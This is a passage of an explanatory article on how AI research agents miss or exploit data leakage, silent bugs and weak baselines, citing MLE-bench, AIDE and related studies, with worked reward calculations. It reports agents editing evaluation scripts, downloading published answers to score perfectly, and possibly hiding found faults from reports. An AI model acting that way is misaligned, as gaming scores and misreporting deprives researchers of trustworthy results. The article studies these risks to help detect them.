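# Data leakage, silent bugs and implausible results that AI research agents fail to notice

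## What research agents do and how a wrong result gets a high score

AI research agents are systems that carry out research, most often in machine learning, with little or no human help. Each is built around a large language model, a program trained on text that can also write code. Ordinary software called a scaffold gives the model its instructions, lets it run commands, stores its candidate solutions and decides which of them to pursue. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if it carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next action within that stage. This definition includes agents that only run experiments as well as those that go from an idea to a finished manuscript.

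Many of these agents use a score to guide their work. A program computes this number, such as the percentage of correct predictions, after each experiment. A high score often means that a method works, but it can also come from test data that leaked into training, a bug that raises no error message, or a comparison with a method that almost any other would beat. An agent that never checks for these causes will report the score as a finding.

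### The agent's loop

AutoResearch, a 630-line Python script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a very simple version of the loop. A language model edits a training script, runs it, and keeps the edit only if a score on held-out data improves. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applied this loop to Amazon's book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) used a similar loop to design an image classifier. The agent chose, coded and interpreted about a hundred experiments over ten weeks.

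One pass through such a loop goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the task and the log of earlier experiments.
2. It proposes a single change and writes down the reason for it.
3. It edits the code and starts the run.
4. When the run ends, it reads the score from the output.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the change stays and becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent reverts it.
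6. The agent records the result and starts again, until the time or the budget runs out.
7. At the end the agent or the scaffold reports the best version.

Safdar and Saadeldin note that the keep-or-discard rule is greedy hill-climbing, a search that accepts every change that raises the score and rejects all others. They attribute most of their agent's preference for small, safe changes to this rule, though they studied only one agent on one problem. The rule also discards repairs to leaks, because removing a leak lowers the score.

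AIDE, a scaffold from the company Weco AI, runs a similar search over a branching tree of scripts. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, write the task as an optimisation problem. Let S be the set of all possible scripts, and let h be a function that gives each script a number, for example its accuracy on validation data. AIDE looks for

s* = argmax h(s), for s in S,

which is the script with the highest number. The language model drafts several scripts, tries to repair those that fail, and improves the best working script by one change at a time. A fixed rule picks which of these to do next, and after N attempts AIDE returns the script with the highest h. This simplifies the search a good deal, since each script stands or falls on its own number. But h is simply given. No step of the algorithm tests whether it measures what the user wants.

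Some research agents use the presence of a metric as a crude check that a run worked. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which covers coding agents that build medical models for clinicians, reproduces instructions telling its agent to search the log file for the metric's name and conclude that the run crashed if the search returns nothing. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), AIDE similarly treats a script as buggy if running it yields error logs and functional if it yields a metric value. A script that computes the wrong thing therefore counts as functional if it prints a number.

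### MLE-bench, and the three uses of data

*MLE-bench* is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, that tests research agents. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built it from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions on a given dataset. They started from 5,673 completed competitions, left out the less rigorously vetted ones that Kaggle's community had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand.

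The agent receives the competition's description, a set of examples with answers and another set without them. It has up to 24 hours, on a machine with one graphics card, to produce a file of predictions. Kaggle often keeps the answers to its own test data secret, so Chan and colleagues usually made a new test set from the public training data, typically a tenth of it. The agent can use a tool to check whether its file has a valid format, but the tool gives no score. Grading code then compares the predictions with the hidden answers and calculates where the result would have ranked among the human competitors.

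Medals follow Kaggle's thresholds. In a competition with a thousand teams or more, bronze requires finishing in the top 10% and silver in the top 5%. With fewer than 250 teams, the top 40% is enough for bronze. The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. The best agent in the 2024 paper scored 16.9%. By February 2026, the top entry on OpenAI's public leaderboard for the benchmark had scored 77.8%.

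In machine learning, the training set is used to fit a model, the validation set to choose between models, and the test set to measure the chosen model once. In MLE-bench, the hidden answers belong to the test set, and the agent itself splits the remaining data into training and validation sets. Each solution therefore has a validation score, which the agent uses to guide its loop, and a test score, which decides the medal and which the agent never sees.

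Whether the hidden test exposes a fault depends on which score the fault inflates. If the agent's code lets validation data into training, the validation score rises but the test score does not. The loop then favours the wrong script, and the hidden test reveals the problem. Chan and colleagues saw a milder mismatch between the two scores when they gave the AIDE agent 100 hours per competition. The number of medals sometimes fell during the run, which they attributed to AIDE's imperfect way of selecting its best attempt. If the benchmark's own files give away answers, as a few of MLE-bench's do, the test score itself rises, and there is no later score to reveal the error.

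Ordinary research offers less protection against leakage than a competition does. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, observe that in a competition an impartial third party prepares the data and withholds the test set, whereas a scientist usually has the entire dataset while building the model. They consider that access a frequent cause of leakage. An agent working on an open research question with all the data in one folder is in the same position as the scientist.

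### How a fault raises the score

Data leakage means that information reaches training or model selection that would not be available when someone really uses the model. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. The main forms, including repeated selection on the test set, look like this:

| Form of leakage | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates across splits | The same photograph sits in the training set and the test set under two file names | Remove duplicates before splitting |
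| Preprocessing fitted on all data | A script multiplies rare cases before it splits the data, so copies land on both sides | Split first, then preprocess using the training part only |
| A feature that encodes the answer | A model that predicts high blood pressure receives the patient's blood-pressure drugs as an input | Ask what anyone would know at the moment of prediction |
| Future data | A model that forecasts March sales trains on figures from April | Test on the latest period |
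| The same person on both sides | Tissue images of one patient appear in both sets, while the claim concerns new patients | Split by person |
| Repeated selection on the test set | A researcher tries twenty settings and reports the best test score | Choose on validation data, test once |

Some of these remedies are routine. For a competition on lung fibrosis, Chan and colleagues grouped the data by patient before splitting off the new test set. For one on fashion purchases, they used the last seven days of the original training data as the test set. The blood-pressure case is harder because whether a feature is legitimate depends on the problem, and judging that takes knowledge of the field. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore decline to divide this type of leakage any further.

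Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, instead sorts leaks by statistical mechanism. Two of the mechanisms bear directly on agents: memorisation, which requires a model that can store individual rows, and selection, which requires only repetition. Every measured score is partly luck, so picking the best of many scores selects for luck as well as quality. An agent's loop consists of repetition, so its best validation score will tend to overstate the method's quality even if the code is perfect. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that people who scaled up Karpathy's loop named this sort of risk as its central vulnerability, citing Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

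Memorisation is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a classifier gets 70% of new cases right. In the test set, 30% of the rows have exact copies in the training set, and the model has memorised those copies, so it gets all of these rows right. On the other rows it does as well as it would on new cases. The measured accuracy is

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

The inflation is the measured score minus the score the same method would get in a valid evaluation. Here it is 9 percentage points. In general, if the model has memorised copies of a share d of the test rows and its true accuracy is a, the inflation is d × (1 − a). Weaker models therefore gain more from the same duplicates, which add 15 points at a true accuracy of 50% and 3 points at 90%.

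A leak like this can reverse a comparison. Suppose a simpler model gets 75% of new cases right but cannot memorise rows. It scores 75% and the worse model scores 79%, so the loop keeps the worse model. The 79% does not look odd enough to check, though a score of 100% might make somebody suspicious.

A silent bug is a coding error that produces plausible output without any warning. Suppose a script asks a model 1,000 questions and can't read the format of 400 answers. It drops those answers and reports 90% accuracy, because 540 of the remaining 600 are right. If unreadable answers count as wrong, the accuracy is 54%. The script runs without an error, and either figure would look normal in a table.

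A baseline is a method that a new method is compared against, and a degenerate baseline is so weak or broken that beating it shows nothing. If 95% of the cases in a medical dataset are negative, a program that always answers "negative" is 95% accurate but never finds a sick patient. If an agent's model is also 95% accurate, comparing it with a coin flip's 50% makes the result look like great progress, even though the model may only be answering "negative" every time.

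In one of Chandran and colleagues' two systems, the score measured how similar the books were within each automatically formed group. The hand-tuned method scored 0.348, which is hard to interpret without knowing that assigning books to groups at random scores 0.26.

That system also shows that a score can rise without any leak, bug or weak baseline. The agent found that it could raise the similarity score by allowing more and finer groups, but the resulting hierarchy was unusable because its deeper levels shrank to single books. Chandran and colleagues call this metric fixation, because the agent optimised the metric without ever questioning whether it was the right one. They had to add a constraint and a further measure of usability themselves. Even then, none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria, which they take as a sign that the criteria conflicted.

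### What an automated check registers

An automated check is a test that needs no human judgment. The usual checks on an agent's work establish much less than a careful researcher would want to know.

| What the check establishes | What a careful researcher would ask |
|---|---|
| The code ran to the end | Did it compute what the plan describes, and on how many rows? |
| The output file is valid | Could the predictions rest on information that real use would not supply? |
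| The score rose | By more than repeated runs differ, and after how many attempts? |
| The score beat the threshold | Is a score this high believable for this problem, and what would a trivial method get? |

Some loops guard against gains that are due to chance. In one of the systems at Amazon, the program kept a change only if the score exceeded the old best by a set margin. That filters out small fluctuations, but a leak that raised the score by nine points would exceed most margins.

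Researchers also use sanity checks, which are simple tests whose right answer they know beforehand. A standard one is to shuffle the labels, the correct answers attached to the training examples, and train the model again. The model now has nothing to learn, so it should perform at chance. If it does better, answers are reaching it by some other route. The test would miss some leaks, including the blood-pressure one, because shuffling also breaks the link between drug and diagnosis.

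*Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026) argues that a broken metric should lead to criticism of the measurement, new controls and an audit of the baseline. A loop that only optimises the same metric again does none of these things.

### Missed, concealed and exploited faults

Return to the classifier that scored 79%, and suppose that the agent's report does not mention duplicates. Several histories would fit. Perhaps the agent never compared the rows of the two sets. Perhaps it came across the duplicates, wrote a remark about them in its working notes, and left the remark out of the report. Or it found the duplicates and picked a model that memorises, because that would raise the score. (Noticing, for an agent, has to mean something observable here: its notes, messages or actions identify the fault. Nobody needs to settle what the model is aware of.)

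The score depends only on the predictions and the hidden answers, so an agent that missed the fault, one that found it but didn't report it, and one that exploited it on purpose can all get the same 79%. The remedies differ, though. Better tests may help an agent that missed the fault, but they do little about an agent that doesn't report what it finds, and an agent that exploits faults on purpose may use the tests to find more faults.

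MLE-bench's own safeguards are designed mainly to detect deliberate rule-breaking. Chan and colleagues supply a tool in which a language model reads an agent's code and logs to check whether the agent wrote its predictions by hand, called on an outside language model for help, or tried to reach data or other resources without authorisation. They ran the tool on all medal-winning submissions, and human reviewers found that every violation it flagged was a false alarm. This is some evidence against those kinds of cheating, but not against accidental leaks, which none of the checks would detect.

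The public leaderboard has a column for known leakage. For submissions after 24 April 2025, OpenAI marks it when the submitters themselves report that their agent used leaked test answers. The top entry, at 77.8%, is marked. If an entry is unmarked, a reader cannot tell whether the agent used no leaked answers, nobody checked, or somebody checked but did not report the result.

Telling these cases apart requires a record of the run's commands, intermediate results and agent notes, which outsiders often cannot get. Ding and colleagues found that, of 24 runnable research systems, 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

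### The human record

People made all of these mistakes long before agents did. Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. Leakage turned up in every review, and the errors affected 294 papers in total. They regard this as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. Because they did not draw a systematic sample, the count can't be used to estimate how common leakage is. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same two researchers, had grown to 648 affected papers in 30 fields by May 2024. A single review of legal research, which examined 171 papers, accounts for 156 of them.

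Kapoor and Narayanan also reworked one case in detail, the prediction of civil wars. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex machine-learning models clearly outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leaks. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and one had given its models features that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. They write that nobody could have found any of these errors from the papers alone, without the code and data.

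## How much leakage, bugs and weak baselines change a measured score

To measure how much a typical fault raises a score, researchers take a pipeline that works correctly, add one fault on purpose and compare the two scores. Reviews of published errors, such as those Kapoor and Narayanan collected, can't be used to measure this because every paper combines different data, models and mistakes.

Most of these studies use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For a model that separates sick patients from healthy ones, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below, one point of AUC means 0.01.

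### Twenty-nine experiments on 2,047 datasets

Roth made the largest set of measurements. He collected 2,047 tables with a yes-or-no outcome, mostly from the public repository OpenML, with a median of 1,901 rows and 18 columns. He ran a correct and a leaky version of five-fold cross-validation on each table. This method divides the rows into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four. Both versions used the same parts and the same random seed. Without leakage, changing only the seed of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, typically moved its AUC by about 0.3 points, so he treats smaller effects as noise.

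Rescaling each column to a common range before splitting the data, the leak that textbooks warn about most, changed the AUC by 0.0 points. Many scripts do this, and it lets the test rows influence the scaling. Roth tried several other kinds of preprocessing on the full data, and none added more than half a point. A chain of such steps lowered the score by 0.7 points.

Selecting on the test set had a much larger effect. When Roth picked the best of ten model configurations by test score, the AUC was on average 4.0 points higher than for a configuration picked at random, and it was higher in 92% of the datasets. With five configurations, the gain was 2.2 points. Using the test set to decide when to stop training added 0.8 points. The estimate for picking the best of ten random seeds is less firm, because Roth reports a gain of 4.5 points in one experiment, but only 1.6 points for random forests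 and none for logistic regression in another.

Some of the 4.0 points is real improvement, because the best of ten configurations is often better than a random one. Roth separates real improvement from luck by assuming that different seeds produce equally good models, so any gain from picking a seed is luck. On this assumption, luck accounts for 88% of the gain at 2,000 rows, or 4.7 of 5.3 points, and a tenth at 10,000 rows, or about 0.4 of 3.9 points. Roth did not test the assumption, but the pattern makes sense, since chance affects scores less on larger test sets.

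Memorisation produced the largest effects. Copying test rows into training added 1.3 to 2.6 points at a duplication rate of 10%, and more than 7 points in the most extreme settings. Decision trees, which can fit every row, gained the most. Balancing the classes by copying rows of the rarer class added 24.7 points in samples of 50 rows and 6.9 points in samples of 2,000.

Roth tested the effect of time order separately, because random splits mix past and future rows. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, random splitting gave an AUC 2.3 points higher than training on the past and testing on the future. On 92 currency datasets, where the past should not help predict the future, he found no such gain.

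Roth's ranking weighs how often a leak occurs as well as how large it is. Selection ranks first, followed by splits that ignore time or other structure, then memorisation, then preprocessing. Selection's top rank matters for agents because their loops select after every experiment. Still, this is one person's study of ordinary tables, without neural networks. Roth discloses that he used a language model as a principal tool for the analysis and the code, and he has not yet released the raw results. When he combined four leaks, their total effect was typically only 3% of the sum of their separate effects. He attributes this to a ceiling set by selection, but that seems inconsistent with the figure, because a ceiling at the level of the selection effect would leave much more than 3%.

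### A smaller benchmark with a different grouping

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, asked the same question with eight datasets, two of them synthetic. He compared 600 pairs of runs, using three kinds of model and five random splits of each dataset. His measure is

ΔAUC = AUC with the leak − AUC without it,

where both runs share the same split and the same kind of model. He groups leaks by what they take from the test set.

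- **Test inputs used.** Scaling columns, or filling in missing values with medians, on the full data changed the AUC by −0.01 and −0.11 points. Neither effect differs reliably from zero.
- **Test labels used.** Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome of the rows in it. Computing those averages on the full data added 2.4 points. Choosing the most predictive columns on the full data added 1.9 points.
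- **Test rows reused.** Copying 20% of the test rows into training added 1.5 points.

Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its rows. If that average includes test rows, each test row's input contains part of its own label, which makes up roughly 1/c of the average in a category with c rows. Sharma measured the effect by adding a randomly assigned category, which contained no information about the outcome. This inflated the score by 5.9 points with about two rows per category, 1.2 points with ten and 0.6 points with fifty.

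| Fault | Roth, points of AUC | Sharma, points of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling fitted on all rows | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Target encoding on all rows | +2.1 | +2.4 |
| Choosing columns on all rows | +0.1, or +1.8 with many columns per row | +1.9 |
| Test rows copied into training | +1.3 to +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Best of ten configurations on the test set | +4.0 | not tested |
| Random split of time-ordered data | +2.3 | not tested |

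The two studies agree closely wherever they test the same leak. They appear to disagree about choosing columns because Sharma added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset, which made the data resemble Roth's tables with many columns. Both found that copied rows raise a random forest's score more than logistic regression's (by 2.6 points versus 0.7 in Sharma's benchmark).

Sharma is most concerned about leaked labels and reused rows, while Roth would check first for leakage from selection. But Sharma deliberately did no tuning, so his benchmark can't measure selection leakage.

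Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Target encoding inflated the AUC by 9.8 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, where models without leakage score about 0.70. It added almost nothing on a wine dataset, because models without leakage already score 0.997 there.

### The same person on both sides

Some of the largest inflation appears in data with several rows per person, which neither study covers in much detail. *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) examines models that detect Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The AUC was 0.892 when the split ignored who was speaking and 0.693 when all of a person's recordings stayed on one side. That is a difference of 20 points, but the sample has so few people that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 33.

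Other data show much smaller effects. For images of leukaemia cells, *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) reports that scores are inflated by 3.9 points when images of the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026), a benchmark of brain signals measured with near-infrared light, tests a related leak between neighbouring moments of one person's recording. Keeping those moments in the same set lowered the average accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.6%, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The type of leak is therefore a poor guide to the size of its effect, which depends on how much a model can gain from recognising the person or the moment.

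### How duplicates can change a ranking

Leakage from duplicates can distort a comparison between methods because it usually doesn't raise every method's score equally. *ADBench* (2022) shows why. It is a benchmark for anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual rows such as fraudulent payments, and it uses 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing.

Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, point out that if a dataset has fewer than 1,000 rows, the official code randomly draws 1,000 rows from it with replacement before splitting the data, so the same row can appear many times. This affects 12 of the 47 datasets they used.

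The amount of overlap follows from simple probability. Let n be the number of original rows. About 700 of the 1,000 draws end up in training, and each of them misses a particular original row with probability 1 − 1/n. So a test row has at least one identical twin in training with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^700.

This gives 60% for a diabetes dataset with 768 rows, 95% for a spine dataset with 240 and nearly 100% for a hepatitis dataset with 80. Bershtman and Cohen ran the official procedure and counted 58.1%, 94.6% and 100%. Across the 12 datasets, the average was 88.5% when the training data included some anomalies. When the training data contained only normal rows, 91.5% of the normal test rows had a twin and none of the anomalies did.

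Now consider a detector that scores each test row by its distance to the nearest training row, where a larger distance means a more unusual row. A row with a twin has distance zero, so it looks as normal as possible. In the second setting only normal rows get this help. Suppose the detector's true AUC is 0.80. A normal row with a twin will always score below an anomaly, and the other normal rows do so 80% of the time, which gives

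0.915 × 1 + 0.085 × 0.80 = 0.983.

The inflation is 18 points. Averaging over several neighbours may not protect a detector, because the hepatitis training data contain about nine copies of each row, so several of the nearest neighbours can be duplicates of the row being scored.

A detector that builds a histogram of each column gains far less, because copying rows at random barely changes the histogram's shape. If its true AUC is 0.85, it is the better detector here but still scores much lower. Inflating scores by 18 points on 12 datasets would raise an average over all 47 by 4.7 points. In Bershtman and Cohen's corrected comparison, the best method leads the strongest older one by only 0.8 points in this setting, so a much smaller distortion could change the ranking.

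The argument is weaker when the training data include anomalies, because anomalies in the test set then have twins too, which makes them look normal. The net effect could be to raise or lower scores. The 88.5% measures overlap and doesn't translate directly into score inflation. The leak also doesn't fully explain why distance-based methods do well on this benchmark, since plain nearest-neighbour distance still had the best average rank after the correction when the training data were clean.

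Duplicates are also common in other benchmarks. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examines the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series datasets. In 17 of them, at least one test series is identical to a training series. In one of these, *PowerCons*, 37% of the test set also appears in the training set.

### Weak baselines and silent bugs

A weak baseline does not change the new method's own score. That score can be valid even when the claimed improvement is false, so checking for suspiciously high scores will not reveal a weak baseline.

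*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) measured how often this might happen in research on graph data, such as molecules or citation networks. It used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one method scored significantly below what another paper had already published for the same method on the same data.

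Ritzert also measured how much of the distance between a paper's listed baseline and the best method of all disappears when the baseline is given the better score another paper had already got from it. If the listed baseline is 70%, the better score is 76% and the best method scores 80%, the better score closes 6 of the 10 points. It closed at least half of the distance in 38.5% of his cases. On some datasets, graph methods can even lose to a plain neural network that ignores the graph. The best known result from such a network on *Cornell* beat every graph method in 57.3% of the papers that used the dataset.

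The 67.1% may be too high. Ritzert acknowledges that his pipeline may merge results from incompatible evaluations, and he doesn't correct for making many comparisons. Checking each score against everything published also favours lucky results, just as picking the best of ten seeds does. McGreivy and Hakim also found weak comparisons in a 2024 review, cited in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). They reviewed 76 papers that claimed to solve certain physics equations faster with machine learning than with numerical methods, and 60 underreported the baselines of the numerical methods.

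Leaving out strong baselines can greatly inflate a measured advantage. In an earlier version of the benchmark in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), a new pipeline led by 41 percentage points on three audio datasets. The lead disappeared when the comparison included a tuned XGBoost, a popular tree-based method, on the same inputs. *When Are Predictions Enough?* (2026) tests whether combining existing models works better with their internal features than with their predictions alone. Leaving out the stronger prediction-only baselines exaggerated the benefit of features by up to 17.2 AUC points on the standard split, but by at most 2.6 points on a stricter one.

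There appears to be no comparable set of measurements for silent bugs, perhaps partly because they have so little in common. The tool *torchtest2* (2026) runs 18 checks for silent bugs in neural networks and detects many bugs that its developers inserted. But in two collections of real silent bugs, most were outside the model, for example in the surrounding code, where such checks can detect little.

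The same bug can inflate a score by very different amounts. When a script drops the answers it can't read, it inflates the score by the accuracy on the remaining answers times the share dropped. At 90% accuracy, dropping 40% of the answers adds 36 percentage points, as in the earlier example, while dropping 2% adds only 1.8.

### What a plausibility check can catch

A plausibility check tests whether a result is believable for the problem. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists typical warning signs of leakage: unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves, and a model that never confuses one class with another.

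Simulations in *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a software package for finding leaks in biomedical models, show which faults would trigger such a check. The simulated inputs had no relation to the outcome, so a model without leakage would have an AUC of 0.50, the level of chance. Adding a slightly noisy copy of the outcome as an input raised the AUC to a suspiciously high 0.99. Adding the average outcome of each patient's rows raised it to about 0.72, which looks like a modest but real discovery even though the entire gain over chance comes from the leak.

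Large inflation is easy to spot only if it pushes the score above what people expect. The Parkinson's models gained 20 points and ended up at 0.892, which is ordinary for a medical classifier. Memorisation makes the problem worse, because weaker models gain the most from it and their scores can also rise the furthest before they look strange.

A fixed limit also rejects valid results. An AUC cutoff of 0.98 would flag valid models on four of Sharma's eight datasets, including the wine data, but would miss the inflated result of roughly 0.80 on the affairs survey. A limit works much better when researchers know the highest score a valid method could reach, as they do when they construct a task with a known ceiling, but they don't know it for most research questions.

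Checking the size of the improvement instead has a similar problem. Most of the leaks in the two benchmarks add between one and five points, and real progress often falls in the same range. Bershtman and Cohen's best method, for example, beat the strongest older one by 3.6 points when the training data included anomalies. A check strict enough to catch a leak of that size would also flag their result.

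Error bars are less helpful than they seem. Roth found that the usual 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation contained the reference score, which he measured on separate data, only about 55% of the time. More importantly, error bars show random variation, so a leak that adds three points to every run doesn't widen them.

Automated scans for leaked inputs can also miss subtler cases. Korkmaz's package tests each input for a very strong association with the outcome. In 50 simulated runs per leak, it always flagged the blurred copy but never the patient averages. He also added three leaky inputs to real ovarian-cancer data, which raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.810. None was associated with the outcome strongly enough to trigger the scan, but a second test that looked at all the inputs together did find a signal.

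Roth and Sharma could detect inflation of two or three points because they ran the same model with and without the leak. Others can make that comparison only if they already suspect a particular leak, and a score that looks normal gives them no reason to suspect one.

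## Why a reward based on the score does not pay for checking

If the score is also the agent's reward, the agent has a reason not to look for leaks, because checking takes time and finding a leak lowers the score.

A metric-based reward can shape an agent's work in two ways. Developers can use it to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) does this with tasks from MLE-bench, where the reward for a valid solution is its score from the grader. A scaffold such as AIDE uses the score only to select scripts and does not train the model.

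### What a check costs and what it returns

Write the measured score as

S = q + b + e,

where q is the true quality of the method, b is the inflation from a fault, and e is noise that averages zero. A check costs c, which is the number of points the agent could have gained by spending the time on another experiment. (In some training methods this cost is explicit. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) charges the agent for running time.) With probability p the check finds a fault, the agent repairs it, and the score loses b. If the reward is S, checking changes the expected reward by

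−pb − c.

The expected change in score from checking is never positive, because a fault's inflation, the amount it adds to the score, is never negative. Suppose one check in ten finds a fault, fixing the fault removes the 8 points it added, and each check lowers the score by half a point. The expected change is then −0.1 × 8 − 0.5 = −1.3 points per check.

Repairing the fault might lead the agent to a better method, so that it loses fewer points. The classifier from the earlier example scored 79% with duplicates and 70% without them, while a simpler model scored 75%. An agent that finds the duplicates and switches to the simpler model loses 4 points instead of 9. But switching can't raise the score above 79%, because the loop would already have kept the simpler model if it had scored higher.

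By contrast, checking for a bug that lowers the score by 8 points gains 0.1 × 8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points on average. An agent that learns from the score therefore has a reason to debug bad results but not good ones, so the bugs that remain will tend to be those that raise the score.

Even once the agent has found an inflating fault, repairing it costs 8 points and leaving it in place costs nothing.

### How large a penalty would have to be

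Now suppose that somebody audits the work later. The audit catches a share a of the faults, and each caught fault costs the agent L points. Checking avoids an expected penalty of paL, so it pays only if paL is larger than pb + c, or

L > (b + c/p) / a.

With the same numbers and an audit that catches a fifth of the faults, the penalty L has to exceed (8 + 5) / 0.2 = 65 points. Correcting the score would take away only 8 points. Even if the audit caught every fault, L would have to exceed 13 points. If the audit caught a fifth of the faults and only one check in a hundred found a fault, c/p would rise to 50 and the threshold for L to 290 points.

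A smaller penalty is enough to make repair worthwhile for an agent that already knows about a fault. The condition is that aL is larger than b, which here means a penalty above 40 points. A penalty between 40 and 65 points would give an agent reason to repair the faults it comes across but not to look for them. An auditor who saw only the repairs might conclude that the penalty was working.

*GRACE-DS* (2026), an environment for data-science agents, has a penalty of this kind. It sets the reward for a step to zero if its validators find certain critical errors, such as leakage of the target or a model refitted on the training and validation data together. A step worth 80 points would lose all 80, which is more than the threshold of 65. But the penalty applies only if a validator finds the error. One validator looks for code that joins the training and validation tables and then fits on the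 result. The share a may be high for such patterns and zero for a leak that no validator covers, in which case no penalty is large enough.

### Three places to measure the score

So far the reward has been the inflated score. Whether checking raises the reward depends on where that score comes from. The table illustrates this with the two classifiers, giving the agent's reward if it keeps the memorising model and if it finds the duplicates and switches to the simpler one.

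| Source of the reward | No check | Fault found | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own reported score | 79 | 75 | −4 |
| Hidden test set, which has the same duplicates | 79 | 75 | −4 |
| Hidden test set, when only the agent's own validation data has duplicates | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| Fresh clean data | 70 | 75 | +5 |

The score rewards the agent for finding either kind of fault only when the hidden test data is clean. If the hidden test is flawed, the score still rewards the agent for finding faults in its own validation, but penalises it for finding the flaw that the test shares.

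Even the gains in the last two rows may be too small to make checking worthwhile. If the check finds a fault one time in ten and lowers the score by half a point, a gain of 5 points only just makes up for the loss. In general, checking raises the expected score only when pg is larger than c, where p is the chance of finding a fault, g is the true quality gained by switching methods, and c is the number of points lost by checking. A leak that adds three points to every candidate doesn't change which one is best, so the agent would still submit the right method but report a score that is three points too high. In that case g is zero, and even scoring on clean data gives the agent no reason to look for the leak.

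**The agent's own score.** *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compared the score from an agent's own evaluation script with the score from a protected copy of that script. The agents, built on two small open models, were told only to improve the metric, and they edited the evaluation script in half of the runs. These edits had no effect when the protected copy determined the score. Atinafu and Cohen count any change to the script as attempted tampering, so the figure does not show that the agents meant to cheat. They recorded no attempts by these agents to read the test data during training. In separate runs with scripted attacks, protecting the evaluation script did not stop leakage, which required a separate block on access to the test files.

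*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that sixty reinforcement learning environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, most often through feedback, tool results or error messages. In a cricket-betting environment, the model won 61.8% of its bets, compared with the 57.5% that a well-calibrated market would imply. The paper describes this as consistent with hindsight, because the model may have seen the match results in its original training data. An agent that noticed it remembered the results and refused to use them would have received less reward.

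Fresh, clean data is harder to arrange than it sounds. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that never reports its own scores. The scaffold hides two tenths of the labelled data, using one to guide the search and the other to pick the final solution. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, the agent's average percentile rank among human competitors was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours. When agents scored themselves on their own splits, the average rank was 56.8 and 56.3, so the extra two days brought no improvement.

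However, the scaffold draws the hidden parts at random from the same data, so duplicates or several images of one patient could still end up in both the hidden and the visible parts. Hiding the labels also offers no protection if the answers are public. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, matched the test questions to their published answers and got a perfect score, compared with a best published result of 0.78.

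Few closed research loops seem to include an outside check. Ding and colleagues found nine systems with such a loop in their sample, and in seven of them the loop only re-runs experiments mechanically. The one system with an externally validated check was built before language-model agents existed.

### Selection among many candidates

An agent does not have to learn anything from its reward for faults to accumulate. If 2% of candidate scripts contain an inflating fault, a search over 100 independent candidates includes at least one of them with probability

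1 − 0.98^100 = 87%.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate then favours faulty scripts. Suppose that 2% of the candidates are faulty and that, apart from the fault's effect, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the fault adds 8 points, the winner is faulty in about 84% of searches. If it adds 3 points, the winner is still faulty in about 29%.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw an extreme case when their agents scored their own candidates. Bugs in the evaluation code sometimes produced a perfect validation score on any split of the data. No other candidate could beat that score, so the search stopped making progress.

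Picking the maximum also inflates the score when there is no fault, because the winner is usually lucky as well as good. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for it. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true quality and u the standard deviation of the noise. In the simplest case, with independent noise, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

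κ × u² / √(s² + u²),

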